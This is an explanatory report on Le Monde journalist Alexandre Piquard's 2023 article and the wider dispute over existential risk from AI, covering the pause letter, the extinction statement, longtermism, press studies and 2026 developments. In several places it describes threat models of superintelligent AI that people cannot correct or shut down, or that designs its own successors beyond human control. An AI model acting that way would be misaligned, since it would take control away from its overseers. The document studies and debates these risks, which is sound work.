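# Alexandre Piquard's reporting on AI existential risk and the open letters of 2023

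## Piquard, Le Monde and the AI dispute of 2023

Alexandre Piquard covers technology for the French daily newspaper Le Monde. In his 2023 article *Derrière l'intelligence artificielle, le retour d'utopies technologiques* ("Behind artificial intelligence, the return of technological utopias"), he wrote about the ideas that inspire technology executives such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI. The article came out while researchers and company heads were publicly arguing over existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

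The argument centred on two open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter, a call to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks also disagreed. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun thought the fear was misplaced.

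### The reporter and the newspaper

The byline of the article, dated 13 June 2023, gives Piquard's name and newspaper but no job title. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian organisation that works on the social effects of genetic technologies, posts the article's standfirst (the short summary under the headline) and first paragraph. The article cites Marcy Darnovsky, then the Center's executive director, which probably explains the Center's interest in it. This report attributes to Piquard only what appears in that public excerpt and uses other writers' work to describe the surrounding dispute. The article is Piquard's only confirmed piece on the dispute, though a technology reporter on a daily paper may well have written others that year.

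Le Monde gave the article a large general readership. Hubert Beuve-Méry founded the paper in Paris in 1944, and it is the most widely read paid national daily in France, with 2.44 million readers in 2021. It has around 500,000 subscribers, including 414,000 to the digital edition. Its politics are broadly centre-left. Since April 2022 it has also published part of its coverage in an English digital edition.

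Existential threats were a minor theme in the European press, though slightly more common than in the North American press. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from six regions by type of AI risk, and existential threats accounted for 9.0% of the European sample and 6.7% of the North American one. Societal risks came first in North America at 50.9%, followed by legal and rights-related risks at 32.9%. The North American shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap. Left-centre outlets, the group Le Monde belongs to, made up 62.5% of the European sample, but these are regional averages, and Le Monde's own figures could be well above or below them.

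### Existential risk and present harms

Human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a permanent loss of human control over the future. A war that killed many millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. Public use of the term in 2023 was looser and included harms far short of ending humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a Business Insider headline from May 2023 in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, calls AI an "existential risk" that could kill or harm "many, many people".

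The usual argument that AI poses an existential risk concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn, until human ability was far behind. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry that a superintelligence might pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, traces later warnings to Good and Bostrom.

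Present harms do not depend on such a chain of steps. If a program that screens job applicants marks down women, an auditor can measure the effect. Job losses from automation can be measured too. Disinformation is harder to trace, but its damage also comes from existing systems. People can often repair these harms afterwards, at least in part, by changing the program or compensating the victims, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

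The two kinds of danger can still support the same policy. Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel*, an April 2023 essay for the French review Esprit, lists discrimination, job insecurity and disinformation alongside loss of control. It grants that all four seem to make a slowdown desirable, to allow time for regulation, agreement on ethical and political criteria, and new bodies to inspect and certify AI systems.

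*Humanity in the Age of AI* again separates these risks, ranking them by the evidence for each. It places job displacement and the concentration of power on a first level of observable risks, and a misaligned superintelligence on a second, speculative level. The paper tests the case for existential risk against the record of 2023 to 2025, a method that suits some claims better than others. If mass unemployment were coming, early signs should appear in employment figures. Human extinction would have no earlier cases, so their absence is weak evidence against it. Evidence about the steps that would lead to extinction, such as how capable AI systems are and whether people can control them, is more relevant, and it changes as the systems do.

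Much of the dispute in 2023 was about which AI risks received attention. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group that studies automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of extinction drew attention away from proven harms. It points out that a United States government text from 2016 and a European Commission text from 2021 discuss the risks of AI without mentioning societal collapse. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the wording of the extinction statement. AlgorithmWatch compares this with Musk's 2013 promotion of the hyperloop, a proposed transport system of capsules, which it describes as a ploy to stop a high-speed railway in California.

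The documents are decent evidence that official language changed, but much weaker evidence of why. Officials could have changed their wording because companies wanted them to, or because GPT-4 and the warnings of senior scientists gave them reason to. A new phrase in a speech also doesn't show that regulators stopped working on discrimination or disinformation.

The scientific journal Nature took a similar line to AlgorithmWatch in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that responsible regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that treating them together lowers the risk of inefficient specialisation. This answers the claim that long-term risk deserves no attention. It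 is a weaker answer to someone who accepts both concerns but thinks that legislators, with limited time, will take up whichever sounds more dramatic.

### From ChatGPT to the June article

OpenAI released ChatGPT, its conversational program, to the public in November 2022 and the more powerful GPT-4 in March 2023. *Intelligence artificielle des experts sonnent l’alarme*, an article in the French-language Egyptian newspaper Le Progrès Égyptien, treats the GPT-4 launch as the symbol of the rapid release of increasingly general AI that could upend many occupations.

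The pause letter followed later that month. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, reported over 1,100 signatories by the night of 28 March. The next day Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, announced his signature through the press-release service CNW and invited journalists to a question-and-answer session.

Le Monde published the opposing view within weeks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a late-April piece from the newspaper's opinion section. In the headline, LeCun, then at Meta, likens the wish to slow AI research to a new obscurantism. The citation names LeCun but no journalist, so it isn't evidence of Piquard's work.

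Hinton left Google in May. Altman spent part of that month on a world tour that included a meeting with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. His warnings at the time also covered near-term dangers. Le Progrès Égyptien reports his fear that AI could "cause serious harm to the world" by manipulating elections or disrupting the labour market. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, and the Science Media Centre, a British press office that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, published expert reactions the same day.

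Piquard's article followed two weeks later, shortly before the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, where AI was to be one of the main attractions.

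## Piquard's June 2023 article on the ideas behind AI

### Altman's promise of abundance

Piquard opens the article with a speech Altman gave in Toronto on 15 May 2023. Altman told the audience that people had lost their optimism about the future, sometimes for good reasons, and that everyone had a duty to revive it. He said the only way he knew to do this was to use technology to create abundance. Piquard calls this a credo. Toronto was one stop on a tour that included Brussels, Rio, London and Tokyo, which Piquard describes as worthy of a head of state.

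According to the standfirst, leaders such as Altman and Musk had returned to a Promethean, even messianic, tone after a rather defensive period for the technology industry, and their ideas drew on movements such as transhumanism and longtermism, which critics consider dangerous. (Prometheus, in Greek myth, stole fire from the gods for humankind.) Editors often write standfirsts, so the wording may not be Piquard's. The Center for Genetics and Society does not reprint Darnovsky's remarks.

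Neither Altman's remarks nor the standfirst mentions extinction. The subject at this point is a promise, similar to one a finance minister might make about economic growth. It fits well with what Ifri (2025), the French institute for international relations, calls technosolutionism, the habit of offering technological "solutions" to social problems that have many causes. Ifri thinks that most of the technology elite share this habit and that it is gaining at the expense of the public interest, starting with the environment. Musk's link to longtermism is firmer, since in 2022 he publicly recommended a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill and called it a close match for his own philosophy.

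SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, went public in June 2026. According to *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), a major part of its pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry was about to create an AI surpassing any human being. As Maréchal reconstructs the reasoning, such an AI could solve all of humanity's problems, so building it as fast as possible is both a moral duty and a rare investment opportunity.

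### Transhumanism and its critics

Transhumanism is a movement to improve human beings and exceed their biological limits through technology. Its argument starts from ordinary medicine, in which doctors already replace hips, correct eyesight and vaccinate healthy people. Transhumanists argue that if ageing and failing memory also make lives worse, we shouldn't leave them alone just because they are natural. They go further than most doctors would, seeking much longer lives, greater intelligence and, in some versions, minds that run on computers. AI interests them partly because a superintelligence might find the necessary techniques far sooner than human researchers.

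Critics worry about who would decide which traits count as improvements. In a 2025 interview, the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length before agreeing that the human race should survive, then said he wanted technology to transform people's minds and bodies. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Torres (2025) compares this vision with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists, who favoured certain groups of people. The comparison is limited because eugenic programmes often relied on state coercion, while transhumanists usually defend individual choice. Critics can answer that private choices also have a collective effect, especially if parents fear their children will fall behind.

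Embryo selection is a present-day case. The Center for Genetics and Society's *AI and Human Gene Editing* discusses another Le Monde article, about Simone Collins and her husband, American campaigners for higher birth rates. The article has no known link to Piquard. Collins announced that she was expecting, to her knowledge, the first baby selected for intelligence. Katie Hasson, the Center's associate director, explained in the same article how embryo selection relates to eugenics. The couple's initiative had received support through a fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Some of the same money therefore reached both advocates of embryo selection and people who warn about AI, but a shared donor is weak evidence of shared beliefs.

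### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that present decisions should give heavy weight, or the most weight, to effects on the far future. Longtermists believe that a person's life matters just as much in a later century as in this one, and that far more people could live in the future than are alive now if humanity survives. They also think people today can affect whether that future happens, for example by lowering the risk of extinction. If they are right, a small cut in that risk could do more good than a large and certain benefit to people alive today.

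A calculation of expected value makes the argument concrete. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose that a government can fund only one of two programmes:

- A vaccination programme will certainly save 1 million people.
- A safety programme will lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000.

About 8 billion people are alive, so the safety programme saves 8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 of them in expectation. Vaccination is clearly better. But if avoiding extinction would allow 1 trillion people to live in the future, the safety programme also preserves 1 trillion ÷ 100,000 = 10 million future lives in expectation, and it beats vaccination by about ten to one.

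Critics object that the comparison depends on a guess nobody can check, because a change of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of extinction is too small to measure. If the true change is 1 in 10 million, the safety programme preserves only about 100,000 future lives in expectation, and vaccination again does more good. If the programme accidentally speeds up dangerous research, it does harm.

Some critics would not count the trillion future people. They hold that someone who never comes to exist loses nothing, and that extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people alive at the time. Another objection, a political one, is that leaders who think they are protecting trillions of people may excuse serious harm to the living, or confuse their company's success with the good of the species.

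Longtermists reply that guesswork is unavoidable, since a government that ignores extinction is in effect guessing that it can do nothing useful about it. Many of them also distrust arguments from tiny probabilities, and think the risk from AI is large enough that they don't need one. To show that future people count, they point out that burying nuclear waste where it will poison people in 500 years seems wrong, although none of the victims exists yet. This is a good answer when the victims will exist anyway, but it is less convincing for extinction, after which there would be no later people to harm.

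The political objection is easier to answer. Longtermists can accept moral rules against harming people, even when breaking those rules would be expected to do more good overall. This makes their view much more moderate than the one critics fear, but it also means they can no longer make every decision by calculating the expected total good.

### From a warning's origin to its truth

Fear of extinction doesn't have to depend on longtermism. In the example above, the safety programme would be expected to save more people alive today than vaccination if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who cares only about those people would then have good reason to fund it. Bengio distances himself from longtermism but still warns of catastrophe.

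Tracing a warning about AI to a movement may explain why it spread in Silicon Valley and why certain executives took it up, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy. If a longtermist claims that developers can't reliably control their AI systems, the claim should be checked by examining those systems. The standfirst of Piquard's article doesn't commit the fallacy, since it reports that critics find the ideas dangerous and makes no claim about the odds of extinction, but a hurried reader could still conclude that the fear was based only on ideology.

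The origins of an idea matter more when the public has to take someone's word for it. Altman told his audience in Toronto that technology was the way back to optimism, and his company sells that technology. Estimates of the chance of extinction also depend heavily on personal judgement, so it is fair to ask what the person making one believes and stands to gain. If the answer is troubling, the estimate deserves less weight, though the risk could still be higher or lower than estimated.

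Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, complains that journalists usually explain too little about these beliefs. Torres argues that they give figures such as Bostrom a platform, though many journalists know little about the worldview behind the warnings. Torres calls this worldview TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism and longtermism. Torres was an active member from 2009 to 2019, and so has inside knowledge but perhaps also the zeal of someone who has left. Piquard's June 2023 article in Le Monde did at least name two of the movements.

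### Existential risk in studies of the press

Warnings about AI were becoming more common when Piquard's article came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The study period ended on 31 May 2023, two weeks before Piquard's article. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, and the share containing language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

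The researchers used software to sort sentences by the kind of situation they describe, then read a sample of 400 danger-related sentences. One reader found broad or unspecified threats from AI in 13% of the earlier sentences and 28% of the later ones; the other found 16% and 30.5%. But most of the growth in alarm concerned specific uses of AI, such as fraud. Ryazanov and colleagues also found more language about leadership and more reported statements, which they take as a sign that executives, politicians and experts had become more prominent. Piquard's article, which opens with a chief executive's speech, fits that pattern.

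Extinction remained a small part of the coverage, at 9.0% of the European sample in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers searched a global news database with 41 keywords and managed to collect the text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out the articles that reported effects of AI and summarised the harms. That left 16,312 articles, and the model sorted their harms into categories.

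The European figure is weak evidence about France. British and Irish outlets supplied 87% of the European articles, and French outlets supplied only 217, about 3%. All 217 were in English, so Le Monde's French-language articles, including Piquard's, could not have been in the sample.

GPT-4o also made mistakes in sorting the harms. In a test on 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had labelled, it found 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of those it classified as existential belonged in other categories. The printed instructions to the model begin the definition of existential threats with unequal access to AI, in almost the same words as the definition of ethical impacts, which looks like a copying error. The model probably relied on the category's name, since it did well on the test, but the percentages are best treated as rough.

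*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, has no French figures. It compares the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and sorts harms into seven categories. Extinction has no category of its own and is counted under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category covered 20.0% of the American articles, but it combines nearly opposite worries. Left-wing American outlets wrote mostly about AI that works badly or has weak safeguards, while right-wing ones concentrated on AI powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction.

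None of the three studies counted articles that explain the beliefs of AI leaders. Whether Piquard's approach was unusual in 2023 therefore remains unknown.

### French coverage after Jacob Coxon's resignation

The question of motives came back in September 2026. On the night of 8 to 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes a public statement in which Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

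Evan Hubinger answered 83 minutes later, according to Le Recul's *Démission chez Anthropic* (2026). At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, the research on making AI systems act as people intend. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan yet.

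A 10 percent chance of AI killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Torres places Coxon in the TESCREAL movement, but a warning about the next ten years is urgent even without counting trillions of future people.

French outlets reported the story within hours. Saillofest's *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026) put Hubinger's estimate in the standfirst and included Coxon's insistence that the warning was not a marketing exercise. Euronews' *Un pari sur nos vies* (2026) opened its summary with the accusation that company leaders dread a catastrophe but are speeding up.

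Some writers attribute the talk of existential risk to the industry's interests. Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, calls existential risk a deliberately vague idea that attracts investors and helps AI companies write their own rules, while the public forgets about energy use and threatened jobs. *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), from the CGT trade union's magazine NVO, also describes it as a way to influence regulation, and says that research has repeatedly refuted the belief. Among American commentators, Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can advertise the technology's power. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that they draw attention away from data centres and military AI.

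The financial interest is real. Le Recul points out that Anthropic was worth $965 billion and preparing to list its shares when Coxon left. But a researcher who quits in protest and a safety lead who admits there is no plan are unlikely choices to promote a share sale. Advertising is a better explanation for executives' speeches, though their warnings can also be true.

NVO's claim of refutation goes too far, because researchers have found weak steps in particular arguments for extinction but haven't shown that it can't happen. The concern also comes from outside AI companies. *Le Lancet classe l'IA malveillante parmi les deux seules menaces d'extinction* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that the medical journal The Lancet reviewed 17 threats to humanity up to 2100 and found that two, nuclear conflict and AI, could cause extinction.

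Guillaud's book review, *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps* (2026), came closest to Piquard's subject. It discusses a book by Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor about converging forms of apocalyptic fanaticism, including one in the technology industry. The religious language, which had been about salvation in 2023, was often about the end of the world by October 2026.

Other outlets examined how a catastrophe might happen. Rochefort (2026), in *IA hors de contrôle*, raises the possibility that people could lose control by gradually coming to depend on AI, without any revolt by machines. Numerama's *L’IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* (2026), republished from The Conversation, describes five scenarios, including an AI that pursues its goals regardless of human survival, biological weapons and nuclear war. It suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's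 effect on societies through unemployment, disinformation and division.

In November, *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (2026), from the Quebec news agency Agence Science-Presse, examined the percentages themselves, which by then ranged from 0.1% to 100%. *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026), Pieuvre's republication of the fact-check, concludes that the risks are real but that nobody can calculate a probability of extinction. That counts equally against treating Hubinger's 10% as a measurement and against confident figures close to zero.

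## The pause letter and the extinction statement

Neither open letter of 2023 quantified the danger. The pause letter called on AI labs to stop a particular kind of work immediately. The extinction statement addressed only how seriously the world should take the risk, which made it much easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

### The demand for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week before the press reported it. The letter called for an immediate halt in training that would be public and verifiable and include all the important developers. If they couldn't arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

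The letter's main reason for a pause is that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asks whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda, take over even the fulfilling jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace humans. It says unelected technology leaders have no right to decide such things. It also quotes OpenAI as writing that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced developers should agree to limit the growth of their computing power. The letter says that point had already come.

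During the six months, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. Most AI research could continue. Developers would also work with governments on new regulators, the tracking of large stocks of computing power, ways to mark synthetic media, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The letter cites human cloning and the modification of inheritable human genes as precedents for holding back a technology.

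Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Musk was the best known of them, and some people suspected he wanted to slow down OpenAI, which he had co-founded and left. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, found the suspicion "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in the drafting, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

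The list of signatories grew from over 1,100 on 28 March to over 1,800 on 31 March, by Reuters' count. The Future of Life Institute reported over 30,000 in its newsletter that day. The difference is probably a backlog of names that the institute had yet to check. Someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters had signed in other people's names, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. By August 2026 there were 31,810 signatories, so nearly all of them seem to have signed in the first few days.

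Few of the signatures came from the leading AI labs, as The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* points out.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The 22-word text reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

A short preamble explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the Center wanted the sentence to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared this concern. A researcher who privately fears a disaster may keep quiet if colleagues seem unworried. A public list of signatories shows researchers that others are worried too, and that everyone else can see this.

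Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories to the extinction statement, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google but notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Hinton and Bengio headed the list; LeCun did not sign. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner at the French national research centre CNRS and the university in Grenoble, also signed. The Center confirmed each signature by email or in person and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

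DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observes that the sentence doesn't explain what the risks are, how to reduce them or who should do it. A chief executive could therefore sign it without cancelling any planned training runs. Altman had often called for regulation that spring, but he had also threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, then partly withdrawn the threat. His signature may have been sincere, but it committed him to very little.

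The extinction statement's vagueness was also useful, because people who disagreed about pauses, licences or treaties could still agree that the danger was serious, and their agreement was newsworthy. Bengio signed both the statement and the pause letter.

### Present harms

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Four of its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days in a reply published through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of AI are already happening and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. It lists the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media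 and the concentration of power. It calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

The critics whose research the letter cited agreed with parts of it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them supporting the marking of synthetic media, which their own paper had proposed. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed such measures. They also objected to the idea that society needed time to adapt to AI, since companies choose which machines to build and could choose differently.

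Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's social effects, similarly complained that hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement needed at the time.

In its published answers, the Future of Life Institute calls discrimination, misinformation, job losses and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and says it had supported the EU's AI law. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. This is a fair defence of the institute's views, and the letter does mention propaganda and jobs. But the letter calls for a halt only to the training of more powerful systems. A bank already using a program that unfairly refused loans could have kept using it throughout the six-month pause.

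*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on whether talk of extinction pushed other risks aside. It examined opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, 74 were actually about it. Three readers sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a concrete short-term risk, a hypothetical or existential one, or no risk at all. From 2022 onwards, the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction had distracted from them. However, the sample is small, and opinion pieces are weak evidence of how regulators spend their time.

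Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, had a different complaint. The letter cited her research too, but it was about how existing AI could worsen climate change, the danger of nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her position doesn't fit the usual division between people worried about the present and people worried about extinction. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes that division as an emerging conflict of identities, in which the details of the pause proposal mattered less than which side someone was on.

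The extinction statement met the same criticism. Fortune (2023) compared AI with social media, which damaged society and young people's mental health without threatening extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepts that the risk may exist but argues that others are as important and much more urgent. It says that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, sooner and more easily. It adds that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to use the technology to gain power and wealth.

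Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had partly answered this in the Center's press release, which names malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks to tackle alongside extinction. The statement's wording also covers a human who uses AI to cause extinction. The statement doesn't address the worry about power, because it proposes no rules that would bind the companies whose leaders signed it.

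### The charge of alarmism

Other critics thought the pause letter made AI look more powerful than it was. Bender said it fed the hype it claimed to oppose. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, safety and effects on jobs were real problems, but not in the way the letter suggested. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the online school DeepLearning.AI, complained in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that "doomsayers" had told their story much better than optimists.

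The Future of Life Institute replied that many AI companies openly aimed to build systems competitive with the best humans at almost any task, and that no known law of nature prevented it. The institute admitted it might be wrong about this. Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cites, gave Reuters a different defence, saying it is sensible to prepare for unlikely events with devastating consequences.

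AI has advanced a long way since 2023, so the pause letter's claim that machines were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks now looks less exaggerated. But greater ability alone doesn't show whether people would lose control of such machines.

### Could anyone enforce a pause?

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter asks for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Ng saw no realistic way to impose a pause without government action, which he thought would be even worse. Fortune quotes his view that it would be anti-competitive and set "a terrible precedent" for governments to stop technologies they don't understand.

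The institute's answer was to measure the total computation used to train a system, which it said most researchers regard as a good guide to how powerful the system is. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above a fixed amount, and only a few developers could afford runs of that size. That rule is clear enough to write down, but to enforce it an inspector would have to know what was running in each large data centre. In the spring of 2023, the tracking of computing power was still one of the measures that the letter called on governments to create, so a pause would have depended mostly on the companies' word.

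The institute thought that the labs might welcome a pause but feared falling behind if they stopped alone, and that a public promise by all of them would remove that fear. It pointed to research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Researchers halted some of these experiments in the 1970s over safety concerns, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for resuming them. The example shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that companies competing for customers and investors would keep a promise to pause.

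In a Globernance essay in Esprit, the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity warns that a ban could make matters worse. Labs might keep training in secret, and outsiders would find it harder to follow research that had been largely open. He also asks how a threat could be so serious if six months were enough to neutralise it.

The letter's supporters didn't think six months was enough. At a press conference, Bengio said that society would need longer to find all the solutions but had to start somewhere, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The institute conceded this too. To people who feared that other countries would use the pause to overtake the leaders, it replied that six months was too short for that. The two answers are consistent, but a pause long enough to finish the new rules would also give rivals more time to catch up, so it would need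 wider international agreement than the original one.

### The letters in France

Several of these arguments reached French readers within weeks. On 6 April 2023, the weekly Courrier international published *Intelligence artificielle. Cessons de jouer avec le feu !* (Noonan, 2023), a Wall Street Journal column by an American writer who doubted that a six-month moratorium would be enough.

Innerarity disagrees with the pause itself. He compares it with the British law of 1865 that made a person with a red flag walk ahead of every motor vehicle. People eventually learned to control cars without holding them to walking pace, and he expects the same of AI. He prefers the image of a ship that the crew must repair at sea because they can't return to port. The EU had been negotiating its AI law for nearly two years, and the law would probably take another two to come into effect after its adoption,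 which he takes as a sign of how complex the subject is. He values the pause letter as a way to get the public's attention, and agrees with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that it was good that the letter existed.

The letter's supporters wanted the safety rules first because nobody could learn from an extinction the way drivers and legislators learned what to change from car accidents.

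Anne Alombert's essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, published in the online review La Vie des idées in February 2025, traces the letter's "digital minds" to a mythology that she associates with transhumanism. She draws on the French philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Georges Canguilhem. Simondon criticised the habit of imagining machines as human doubles with souls of their own. Canguilhem argued in 1980 that phrases such as "artificial brain" had passed from science into advertising, where they hid the people who made the decisions.

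Alombert thinks the letter poses the problem badly, though she doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. She says the world faces a new industrial revolution that automates intellectual work. People who let a program write for them may lose the ability to express themselves, and a program that predicts the most probable words will tend to remove whatever is original. She blames the near-monopolies that develop these systems and offers Wikipedia, where volunteers debate and correct one another's texts, as an example of a better use of technology.

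Alombert's criticism applies more to the letter's vocabulary than to its argument, because a program can be hard to predict or control without having a mind in any deep sense. She also describes the letter as published by "Elon Musk and other experts", which overstates Musk's role.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts that advised the government, mixed up the two texts in its March 2024 report. The report describes a declaration on human extinction that 60 experts and famous people signed in the spring of 2023. This is plainly the extinction statement, but the footnote cites the pause letter, and both texts had far more than 60 signatories.

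The mistake matters because the commission then discusses a pause. It cites an Ipsos survey from May and June 2023 in which 68% of French people thought AI development should pause, compared with 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese. A reader could easily take these figures as support for the declaration the commission had just described, which doesn't ask for a pause. The figures don't quite match the pause letter either, since it would have let most AI development continue.

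The commission said that today's AI would not end humanity and that hypothetical threats shouldn't dominate policy. But it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and help govern them internationally, a position closer to the pause letter's than its tone suggests.

### After 2023

There was no general pause in 2023, and the labs went on to train systems far more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's next large appeal called for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed time limit. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports more than 700 initial signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald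 Trump. By August 2026 the appeal had 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

The new demand avoids the complaint that six months is too short, but someone would have to decide which training runs count as work towards superintelligence and when scientists and the public agree enough to lift the ban.

In July 2026, staff of several rival AI companies made a more cautious request, asking the United States government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They didn't ask any company to slow down at that point, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause.

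In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and its methods for making AI behave as intended, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay was public, like the pause demanded in the pause letter, but it was about a quarter as long and didn't bind any other developer. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

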